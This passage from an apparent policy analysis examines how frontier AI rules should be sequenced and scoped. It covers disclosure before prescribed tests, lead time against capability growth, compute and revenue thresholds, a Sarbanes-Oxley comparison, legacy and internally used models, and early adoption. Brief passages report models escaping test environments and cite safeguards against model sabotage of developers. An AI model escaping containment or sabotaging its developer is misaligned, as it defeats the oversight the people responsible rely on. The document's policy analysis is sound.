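The argument for requiring disclosure first is that developers hold much of the evidence that regulators and other outsiders lack. The science of AI evaluation is also immature, and developers haven't settled on what to publish. The state should therefore require them to publish this evidence under clear standards that policymakers set. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and reports of harm after release then give the state ways to check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues call this evidence-generating policy,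 because the early rules produce the information lawmakers need to write later ones.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others applies the same approach to the evidence dilemma. Requiring disclosure lets lawmakers act early without committing the state to a particular safety practice. If later evidence supports a different practice, they can require that one instead.

The virology tests from 2025 illustrate the risk of writing a specific test into law too early. OpenAI's o3 looked no better than its predecessor on the single-answer version, but a harder version revealed an improvement. If a legislature had prescribed the single-answer version, the regulator would have needed new legislation, or at least a new rule, to switch to the harder one.

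Formal standards carry a similar risk. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), existing AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models, and standards bodies update them less often than developers update their frameworks. These standards do have well-developed terms and practices, drawn from fields such as aviation and medical devices, so a law could use their terms without adopting their tests.

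A rule-maker should treat the California and Carnegie reports as one argument that its supporters have developed over time, not as independent support for this position. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report, helped write the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

Both reports recommend more than disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues present their eight principles as a package that includes third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harms. They also want policymakers to draw on predictions and simulations as well as harms that have already occurred. The Carnegie report argues that even with SB 53, California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

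### The case against waiting for tests

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that under SB 53, a developer can disclose a catastrophic risk without having to reduce it. Market pressure or embarrassment might still push the developer to act.

A second problem undermines the evidence argument. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) points out that two companies with equally capable models can reach opposite conclusions about safety because each sets its own threshold. Meta's framework, for example, made safeguards mandatory only when every capability needed for an attack was present, whereas other developers might act when only some were. A regulator could read both companies' reports and still not know which conclusion was right.

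The standard report fields reduce this problem and take little work, so they should start alongside the frameworks. They can't eliminate it, because developers will still run different tests. Bommasani and colleagues anticipated part of the problem when they asked policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish. They also warn that early design choices are hard to undo. Companies and regulators may build their systems around a loose reporting format, which would make it hard to replace even if the rule is easy to repeal.

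Capabilities may also advance faster than the requirements are phased in. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. A report published with the finished model comes too late to address those earlier dangers.

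On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom released recommendations for much stronger rules. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for every company, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, and have the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. In February, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, had predicted only that requirements for outside audits might return under the next governor, according to *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

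The recommendations for stronger rules followed within a year, but they are weak evidence that starting with disclosure works. Random Lengths News links the announcement to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and to fears about automated AI research, and it doesn't mention the reports that SB 53 requires. The recommendations also aren't law yet, so they don't show how quickly a state can get from disclosure to binding tests.

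When the law has no release conditions, governments may improvise them. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific legal authority to block the release and no stated threshold for doing so. By August, according to ARI, the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. If release conditions come last in the timetable, developers may therefore face unwritten ones in the meantime.

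Some safety rules don't need a mature test. In October 2026 about 400 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for strict containment of models capable of cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to adopt these standards immediately, while governments worked on formal oversight. Models would initially stay isolated from outside networks. An inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without knowing how capable the model is.

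Containment would score at least 4 for severity and probably 3 or more for maturity, which would put it near the disclosure requirements in the table. Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, argues that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. His argument is an objection to the researchers' wider fears, but it also supports containment, since a containment standard would require better engineering.

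A legislature can't require a common test that nobody has built, so the objections to starting with disclosure, though strong, don't show that prescribed tests could come first. The legislature can pay for work on common tests from the day disclosure begins and set simple rules of conduct, such as containment, in the meantime.

### Sequences that others have proposed

Under ARI's blueprint, the federal government would set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework and examine each developer from the outset. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its own framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could later help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always be the one to judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

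The handover would have three phases. In the first, the government would conduct all the examinations itself. In the second, it would share the work in each area of risk with one accredited verifier chosen by the developer. In the third, two private verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still conduct some examinations so that its staff didn't lose the skill.

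None of these phases has a date. Work passes to private verifiers only when an official certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited capacity exists in that area. If the market never develops, the government keeps doing the work itself. This handles dependence well, but it requires many skilled government staff at the start, when they are hardest to find.

ARI also addresses the fear that capabilities will advance faster than the rules. Developers would report quarterly on how far they had automated their AI research, and would report any material change within four business days. The government could order a halt to dangerous activity, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which would reduce the disadvantage to companies that look hardest for problems.

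The blueprint is weaker when a requirement needs to be reversed. Regulators could raise the safety standard in each review but never lower the level of protection. They could relax a technical requirement only if advances in safety made up for it. This stops companies from lobbying standards down, but it also makes early mistakes hard to correct. If regulators based a demanding threshold on a poor test, they would have to prove that dropping the threshold left the public no less protected. Rule-makers who adopt this approach should therefore start with thresholds backed by solid evidence.

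Ayobami puts enforcement in the last of three phases. In the first, the regulator registers developers, opens channels for sharing information, and drafts reporting templates and common risk categories, but imposes no penalties. In the second, developers apply mandatory thresholds, run evaluations and report the results, while the regulator accredits outside evaluators. Licences, penalties, audits and compulsory outside testing begin in the third.

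The plan gives a regulator time to learn from early reports before it punishes anyone. But the plan dates from April 2025, and its first phase is out of date because California now has penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish required documents or report incidents. Delaying all penalties now would weaken that law and give companies less reason to report accurately when the regulator most needs accurate reports.

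Ayobami's best contribution is a comparison with bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Before the 2008 crisis, banks designed their own scenarios. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard ones, though banks could still use their own models to project losses. A regulator could similarly give every developer the same dangerous task while letting each use its own harness. The results would at least concern the same task, though they wouldn't be perfectly comparable, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. This could be an intermediate step between disclosure and a fully prescribed test.

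Schuett and co-authors (2024) argued for moving from principles to rules over time. A principle might be that developers must test for dangerous cyber capabilities with suitable methods. A rule might name the test and require ten attempts at each task. The principle leaves room for better methods but is harder to enforce, because a company can defend many methods as suitable. The rule is easier to check but goes out of date sooner. Based on the scores above, incident reporting is ready for specific rules now, while evaluation of dangerous capabilities mostly isn't.

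The UK's AI Security Institute has a more cautious plan. In October 2026 it said it would work with developers to establish good technical practice, which could later inform formal standards, but wasn't seeking to impose requirements. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it is well placed to find out which methods work. Its plan sets no date for making good practice compulsory, so a government that relied on it would have to set one.

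These proposals differ most on when the government should start testing models. ARI wants it to start at once, while Ayobami wants it to spend the early phases on templates, thresholds and accreditation. The right choice depends on whether the government already has staff who can do the testing. A government with a capable testing institute, as Britain and the United States have, has little reason to wait. A government that would have to hire testers from scratch might do better to begin with disclosure requirements and use other governments' test results where it can.

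### What lead time costs

Lead time is the gap between adopting a requirement and bringing it into force. Developers use it to prepare, and regulators use it to hire staff and write guidance, while the models continue to improve.

Illinois enacted its audit requirement about 18 months before the first audits fall due in January 2028. METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, is one way to estimate how far models might advance in that time. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, it will double 4.5 times in 18 months and grow about 23-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 2.6 times and grow about 6-fold.

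Fist and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. UK AISI says only that task length in its cyber tests has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. The table uses four months as a fast case.

| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
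| 12 months | 8-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 12-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 28-fold | 11-fold |

METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was 11.3 hours. Over 18 months, that would grow to about 256 hours (more than six 40-hour working weeks) at the fast rate, or about 67 hours (less than two working weeks) at the slow rate. A legislature that chose its audit date in 2026 couldn't know which of these levels the audited models would have reached.

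These figures extrapolate a measure that is already near its ceiling, because METR has too few tasks long enough to test the best models. The doubling rate could change, and UK AISI's finding about computing caps means that part of any trend may come from how evaluators run the tests. The time horizon also doesn't measure risk, which depends as well on what a model can do outside software, who has access to it and how well its safeguards hold. A model that can work on software for six weeks therefore isn't 23 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one that can work for 11 hours.

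Lead time affects some requirements more than others. Illinois's auditors will examine the company rather than its models, so their questions will still make sense if the time horizon grows 23-fold. A prescribed test could be useless by then because every new model might pass it. Numerical thresholds could become useless in the same way.

A legislature can therefore set the duty before the details of the test are settled. It could announce in 2026 that developers must run a common cyber test from January 2028, and have the regulator publish the test in July 2027. Developers would still have 18 months to hire staff and prepare their systems. The test would be six months old when it took effect, so at the fast rate the horizon would have grown about 3-fold since publication, compared with 23-fold over 18 months. But the regulator would have to publish the test on time, and the EU has already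 delayed some AI duties because the standards behind them weren't ready.

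## Choosing which developers and models are covered, and from when

After putting the requirements in order, rule-makers have to decide which developers and models each one covers, and what event starts the duty to comply. They can define coverage by the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's capabilities, or its release date. Most frontier AI laws combine at least two of these tests.

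| Test | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Very large models, even before training ends | Efficient smaller models, and gains from extra computing at run time | Stop just below the line, or distil a large model into a small one |
| Revenue | Companies that can afford the work | Well-funded newcomers with few sales | Hold down or postpone sales |
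| Capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Test weakly |
| Release date | Every new model | Older models, and those the developer never releases | Release early, or keep updating an old model |

### Computation, revenue and capability

Developers can estimate training computation before they have a model to test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should make that estimate before its main training run. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission can learn about a model before anyone can evaluate it.

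A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, that at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. The projections for 2030 are 357 models above 10²⁵ and 239 above 10²⁶. If they are right, two-thirds of the models above the EU's threshold will also be above the American one, so the tenfold difference between the two will matter much less than it does now.

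The total also depends on what the rule counts. The EU guidelines include computing used to generate private training data, but leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any "parent" model used in distillation. Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one, the parent. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations training a large model, 10²⁴ generating examples with it, and 6 × 10²⁴ training a small model on those examples. The small model's total is 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. The company might still have to show that the small model is a separate model, because the guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model.

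Providers' estimates also need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

A computation test also doesn't account for how people run the model after training. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the same model can score far higher when it reasons for longer.

The EU can correct such errors. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't cite its safeguards as evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Sexton notes that the California and New York laws don't explicitly grant a power to designate models by capability.

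The states' $500 million revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford frameworks and audits. It would miss a start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns $400 million. In Illinois, that company would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't have to publish anything about its risk assessments. Splitting a large company in two wouldn't avoid the test, because affiliates' revenue counts. Moving to another state wouldn't help much either, because the three state laws form what Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a de facto national standard for developers that operate across the country.

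The EU keeps small companies covered but makes compliance easier for them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows small and medium-sized companies to be exempted from some reporting. These companies can also ask the EU's AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. For safety tests, this is better than exempting small companies entirely, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's income.

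A capability test comes closest to what lawmakers care about. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU Code, includes one for cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then check the identity of users who want access to the model's advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse.

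This is circular, because a developer must test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law requires thorough testing. A developer could also avoid being covered by allowing the model only one attempt at each exercise, which would keep the hypothetical model from earlier below the 70% threshold.

Rule-makers can combine the tests to cover some of these gaps. Computation is a good first screen because it is easy to check, as long as the regulator can add a small model with dangerous abilities and remove a large one without them. Revenue can then determine how much paperwork a developer has to do.

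### What happened at a size threshold in accounting

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers evidence on how companies respond to a size threshold. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave companies with a public float below $75 million more time to comply. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors or others who control the company.

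*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) lists the SEC's changes to the timetable. Each date in the table is the earliest financial year-end to which section 404 would apply.

| SEC decision | Larger companies | Companies below $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | 15 September 2003 | 15 September 2003 |
| May 2003 | 15 June 2004 | 15 April 2005 |
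| February 2004 | 15 November 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | Already complying | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | Already complying | 15 July 2007 |
| August 2006 (proposed) | Already complying | 15 December 2007, with the auditor's report a year later |

Small companies never had to get the auditor's report. Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016).

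In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used the staggered start as a natural experiment, since some companies had to comply while others could wait. He found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, as its designers intended, but also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. According to Gao and colleagues, an earlier version of his study found that audit fees doubled at small companies in their first year of compliance.

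Section 404 probably didn't cause the whole increase in audit fees across the market. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that fees rose by 42% even at companies that didn't yet have to comply. Section 404 may have caused some of that rise indirectly, because small companies had to compete with large ones for a limited supply of auditors. The same could happen in AI if large developers hire most of the qualified evaluators.

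The GAO, which audits the US government's programmes, found that compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley cost non-exempt companies 19% more than exempt ones in a non-representative sample of 96 companies. Compliance still cost the smaller, exempt companies more relative to their size, and audit costs generally rose when a company lost its exemption.

Some companies took steps to stay below the $75 million line. Gao and colleagues measured how the gap between companies under the line and somewhat larger ones changed from 1999–2001, before the law, to the period from June 2003 to the end of 2005. The smaller companies began to invest less, pay out more cash to shareholders and reduce the number of shares held by outsiders.

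They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial year. The SEC measured public float on the last business day of that quarter, so a brief fall in the share price could keep a company exempt for another year. All these effects were weaker at companies further below $75 million, which suggests that the threshold caused them. Gao and colleagues didn't establish whether managers were saving their shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny, and they left open whether society gains from exempting small companies.

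*Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (Dharmapala, 2016) studies the cost of the rule by looking at how companies gather just below its threshold. The more companies gather there, the more expensive they must expect crossing it to be.

Only part of this evidence applies to the dozen or so frontier developers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each take in hundreds of times the $500 million threshold every year, so they won't shrink to avoid an audit. A younger company near the threshold might postpone a contract from December to January to stay under it. But Illinois counts revenue over a whole calendar year, which is harder to manipulate than the share price on one day.

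Computation is easier to adjust. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and probably lose little capability. There are too few developers for a statistical study like Iliev's, but a regulator can ask each one about any training run that ended just below the threshold.

The case for exempting small companies is weaker in AI than in financial reporting. Errors in a small company's accounts mostly harm people who chose to deal with it, such as its investors and lenders, whereas a small developer's model could harm people who have never heard of the company. High compliance costs are therefore a reason to simplify or subsidise compliance, but a weak reason to leave the model untested.

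The repeated delays offer the lesson that applies most directly to AI developers. Gao and colleagues note that the first extension led companies to expect more extensions and perhaps a full exemption, and that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced further extensions. A developer that expects another delay has little reason to prepare, and each delay gives the companies that benefit from it a stronger interest in securing another.

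### What starts a duty

A duty can begin on a calendar date, when a developer releases a model, when it crosses a threshold, or when the regulator or a standards body publishes a technical standard.

The simplest option is to have the rule take effect on a set calendar date. Every covered developer starts on the same day, so readers know which reports follow the new rule. A set date suits duties that don't depend on a particular model, such as having a safety framework or reporting incidents. But the necessary tests, auditors and guidance may not be ready by then.

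Under a release trigger, developers report when customers and the public most need the information. This also spreads out the regulator's work, since developers release models at different times. But developers control the timing. One that releases a model just before the rule takes effect might not have to report for a year, while a rival might have to report within a week. A release trigger also leaves out models that developers use only internally.

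Threshold triggers set start dates for companies that become large after a rule takes effect. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Qualification depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, the company qualifies as large on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty begins on 1 April 2029.

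The 90 days apply only to the audit. The company must have a safety framework on 1 January, although it will have seen its revenue growing for months. A large company that is new to AI could get less warning. For example, a retailer with $10 billion in revenue would become a large frontier developer, and need a framework, on the day it began training a model above 10²⁶ operations.

Ninety days is probably enough to hire an auditor, if qualified ones exist. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The text requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the finished report, so a developer that has just become large could hire its auditor on time and still publish its first audit much later.

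Rule-makers also need to decide when a company stops being large. An Illinois developer with revenue of $510 million one year and $490 million the next would lose its large status after the second year. The SEC made it harder to leave its stricter category. Until December 2005, a company that had passed $75 million could return to the lighter rules only after its revenue and public float had both been below $25 million for two years. A lower exit threshold stops companies from moving in and out of the stricter category, but it also gives them more reason to stay below the entry threshold, because crossing it is harder to reverse.

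The fourth trigger, publication of a standard, prevents a duty from starting before anyone knows how to meet it. Section 404 had fixed dates, and the SEC moved them partly because guidance was missing. The auditing standard appeared only in March 2004, about eight months before the first companies had to comply. Managers had no guidance of their own, so they used the auditors' standard.

That standard turned out to be poor. A researcher quoted in Accounting Today's *Audit fee increases don't lead to better audit quality, says study* said it required a lot of unnecessary and wasteful work, and the auditing regulator replaced it in 2007. The companies covered first had paid to comply with rules that lasted about three years.

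A duty that takes effect only once a standard is published may never start, and developers who help write the standard may have reasons to delay it. The EU partly addresses this by letting providers rely on the Code of Practice until standards bodies finish the formal standards, and by letting the Commission write common specifications if those standards are late or unsatisfactory. An AI law could similarly require a common cyber test from 12 months after the regulator publishes it or from a fixed date, whichever comes first, with a simpler interim test ready in case the final one is late.

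### Models already on the market

When a new rule takes effect, the regulator can exempt existing models, give their developers more time, or accept a reduced report.

Exempting older models costs the least, and the state laws that tie model reports to a model's release have much the same effect on those reports. Exemption is reasonable for an old model that few people use. But if nobody reported on the old model, readers can't tell whether its replacement is more dangerous. Exemption also leaves out older models with published weights, which people can go on using for years.

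The EU gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines reduce what they must do by then. Developers don't have to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, if they can't undo what they did in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if getting that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training data.

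Because providers make these disclosures in documents about copyright and training data, the relief seems meant mainly for data problems. It gives a provider little reason to skip safety tests, because a developer can run a cyber test on a model from 2024 without retraining it, and can add monitoring or filters if the result is worrying.

From 2024 to mid-2026, the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, changed about every seven weeks (median). At that rate, it would change about fifteen times during the EU's two-year period. By August 2027, many of the models that got extra time will be obsolete, and their providers may withdraw them without ever having reported on them.

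Giving older models until August 2027 to comply would be acceptable if they stayed as they were, but the guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model and apply the deadline to its entire lifecycle. Suppose a provider released a model in July 2025, then trained it further in 2026 until it could carry out attacks that the original couldn't. Read literally, the guidelines give the improved version until August 2027 as well, while a weaker model that another company first released in September 2025 had to comply at once. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

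A cutoff date also rewards early release. Launching a model a day before the EU's cutoff gave a provider two more years to comply, so a company with a nearly finished model had a reason to shorten its final testing. It is hard to tell whether any company did this, because developers have commercial reasons to release early anyway.

Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by setting the cutoff in the past, for instance on the day they introduce the bill. The duty would still begin in the future, so nobody would face a penalty for earlier conduct. Lawmakers can also shorten the extra time, since gaining six months is less tempting than gaining two years.

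A rule-maker could handle existing models in this order:

1. If the developer has withdrawn the model and never published its weights, require nothing.
2. If the model is among the most capable that the developer offers, require a full report within six months.
3. For any other model still in use, require a reduced report within six months.
4. If the developer makes an existing model more capable, end the relief and require a full report before the change reaches users.

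The reduced report would contain only information the developer already has, such as the tests it ran, the settings, the results and the safeguards in place. The developer would state which details are missing and why, but wouldn't have to run new tests. Six months also has a precedent in the EU Code, under which a provider updates its report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

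### When a changed model counts as new

Developers often improve a model after release by training it further, giving it new tools or letting it reason for longer. The rule has to specify which of these changes require a new report.

Under the state laws, a developer must report when it releases a "substantially modified" version. Because Illinois leaves each large developer to define the phrase, two companies could make the same change and only one would report it.

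Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that, under EU rules, further work by the original provider never creates a new model. An outside company, however, becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough threshold for a significant change is computation equal to a third of what went into the original.

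Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An outside company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵, to modify the model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ would therefore be covered only if it didn't know the original total and couldn't estimate it. The original developer can thus impose duties on its own customers by keeping that total secret.

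The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications today reach the threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. The threshold also does not capture some dangerous modifications, because someone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests using a tiny fraction of that compute. Such a modification might still count as a significant change in systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but a company that checked only its compute use would conclude that it was exempt.

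Illinois's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the computing power used in the original training. If so, a few hours of fine-tuning could make that company a frontier developer. An explicit exemption for those who make minor changes to somebody else's model would remove the doubt.

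The EU Code avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a provider to update its report when it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its earlier argument for the model's safety. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing at run time, a serious incident and better test methods. If the provider itself makes such a change to the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before users get the changed version.

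For example, a developer might give an existing model the ability to run programs on other computers, without further training. Under the one-third rule, this change does not count because it uses no training computation. In Illinois, whether it counts depends on the developer's own framework. The Code names access to additional tools as a possible reason for an update, so it is the most likely of the three to lead to one.

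The Code also reduces the work for models that are no more dangerous than one the provider has already dealt with. To qualify as one of these "similarly safe or safer models", a model must be compared with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The provider must also know it well, as it would one of its own, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

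The new model has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, for instance in tools or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

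This is a sensible way to save effort, and the limits on what can serve as a reference keep small increases from adding up unnoticed. Its weak point is the benchmarks. On the single-answer virology test, OpenAI's o3 would have looked no more capable than o1, although it did better on the harder version. The Code does require a wide safety margin for measurement error and benchmarks that are at least state-of-the-art. A regulator could add that a benchmark doesn't count if the models have reached its ceiling.

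### Models used only inside the company

Developers use their most advanced models internally before they release them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced cyberattack abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before its public announcement. During such a period, a model can write the company's code, help train its successor and access sensitive systems.

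Illinois's release trigger doesn't cover internal use before release. The state defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is research or evaluation. A developer could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a model report.

Illinois requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. If a developer began using a model in early January, released it six weeks later and sent its summary at the end of March, the agency would learn about the internal risks more than a month after the model's public release. A developer that made no assessment would have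 nothing to summarise, at least until 2028, when its framework must describe how it assesses internal use.

The EU's rules apply mainly to models on the market, but the European Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. This covers models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model used internally to answer a bank's customers would probably qualify. It is less clear whether one that only writes code for the developer's next model would. If a developer plans to sell a model, the developer's duties start before the model reaches the market, because the guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run.

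Maheshwari and colleagues propose one internal report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Developers would write one whenever they began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use was safe. The report could generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, which would limit the work. Details about threats from insiders would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

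The METR template goes further and sets conditions that a developer must meet before using a model internally. If the model succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, the developer must limit the model's opportunities for sabotage and test those limits. The developer must also have a written argument that the model won't sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI progress. A governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the argument.

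Few governments could review such arguments quickly today, but requiring a confidential notice would be much easier. The law could require a large developer to send one when it first uses a substantially more capable model internally. The notice would list the model's access to tools and sensitive systems, the safeguards in place and the tests completed so far. The full internal report could follow within 30 days. Under these rules, the regulator would have had both documents for a model like Mythos Preview at least a week before the public announcement.

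## Making early adoption the default or leaving it optional

Large developers in Illinois have about 18 months between the passage of the state's law and the start of its framework and audit duties. Some could meet those duties within weeks, while others will need most of the 18 months. A rule-maker who leaves such a gap has to decide whether companies that are ready should start early, and whether those that wait must explain why. These decisions affect how much the regulator learns before the duties take effect, and how far readers can trust the results published in the meantime.

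### Five settings

A rule can treat early adoption in any of five ways:

- Forbidden: every developer keeps to the old rule until the effective date.
- Permitted: a developer may switch early, and nothing follows if it doesn't.
- Rewarded: a developer that switches early gets something in return, such as simpler paperwork or more certainty about how the regulator will treat it.
- Default: every developer switches early unless it opts out and publishes its reason.
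- Required: every covered developer switches early, which in effect brings the effective date forward.

| Setting | Cost before the effective date | What the regulator learns | Competitive pressure | What outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | None | Nothing from real use | None | Nothing about the new rule, but old-style reports stay comparable |
| Permitted | Volunteers bear it | How the rule works at willing companies | Volunteers may reveal weaknesses that rivals keep hidden | Little from a company's silence |
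| Rewarded | The reward offsets part of it | How it works at a wider group | The reward makes up for some of the exposure | Adoption may reflect the reward more than good practice |
| Default | Most developers bear it | How it works at most companies, and why the rest can't or won't comply | A company that opts out has to defend its choice | A good deal, if the reasons are specific |
| Required | Everyone bears it | How it works at every company, including the least prepared | Equal for all | Every company's results, at whatever quality it can manage |

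Forbidding early adoption keeps every developer's reports on the same basis until the changeover, but it seems perverse when the aim is more openness. A regulator could keep most of the comparability by letting developers publish the new information early, as long as they also keep publishing the old.

Accounting standards usually permit early adoption, sometimes with conditions, as IFRS 16 did for leases. A regulator could reward AI companies that start reporting incidents early by giving them early protection, such as limits on how the government may use what they disclose. Piper Alderman notes that Australia's November announcement doesn't address such limits, although a review released the same day recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses.

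British listed companies already face something like default adoption, since they must follow the corporate governance code or explain why they don't. Australia's plan would go further and impose binding duties on every frontier company operating in the country.

### How volunteers distort the average

Suppose a regulator would score six developers 90, 80, 70, 50, 40 and 30 out of 100 on how fully they report their safety tests, for a mean of 60. If early adoption is optional and only the top three opt in, the published mean is 80. The three published scores are accurate, but anyone who used their mean to represent the whole industry would overstate the industry's mean by 20 points.

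The distortion causes more trouble when the rule becomes compulsory. The other three developers then publish for the first time, the mean falls from 80 to 60, and reporting seems to have got worse in the year the law took effect. Even if all six had improved by 10 points in the meantime, the published mean would fall from 80 to 70. The regulator can avoid this mistake by also tracking the average for the three developers that reported early, which in this case would have risen from 80 to 90.

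The table shows how the mean could change with the setting. Which developers join in each case is invented.

| Setting | Scores published | Published mean |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 90, 80, 70 | 80 |
| Rewarded | 90, 80, 70, 50 | 72.5 |
| Default | 90, 80, 70, 50, 40 | 66 |
| Required | 90, 80, 70, 50, 40, 30 | 60 |

A reward might attract a different company. If the reward is lenient treatment, the developer with 30 has the most to gain. If it joined instead of the developer with 50, the mean would be 67.5. The published average gets close to the true average only when the weakest reporters join, and they are usually the hardest to persuade.

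Predicting who will volunteer is harder for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score in hacking can worry regulators but also attract security companies as customers. Suppose four developers' models would score 72%, 64%, 55% and 41% on a new cyber test, a mean of 58%. If the two developers with the highest scores didn't publish them, the published mean would be 48%. If the two with the lowest scores didn't, it would be 68%. Readers who didn't know the developers' motives couldn't tell whether the published mean was too high or too low.

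### When silence is informative

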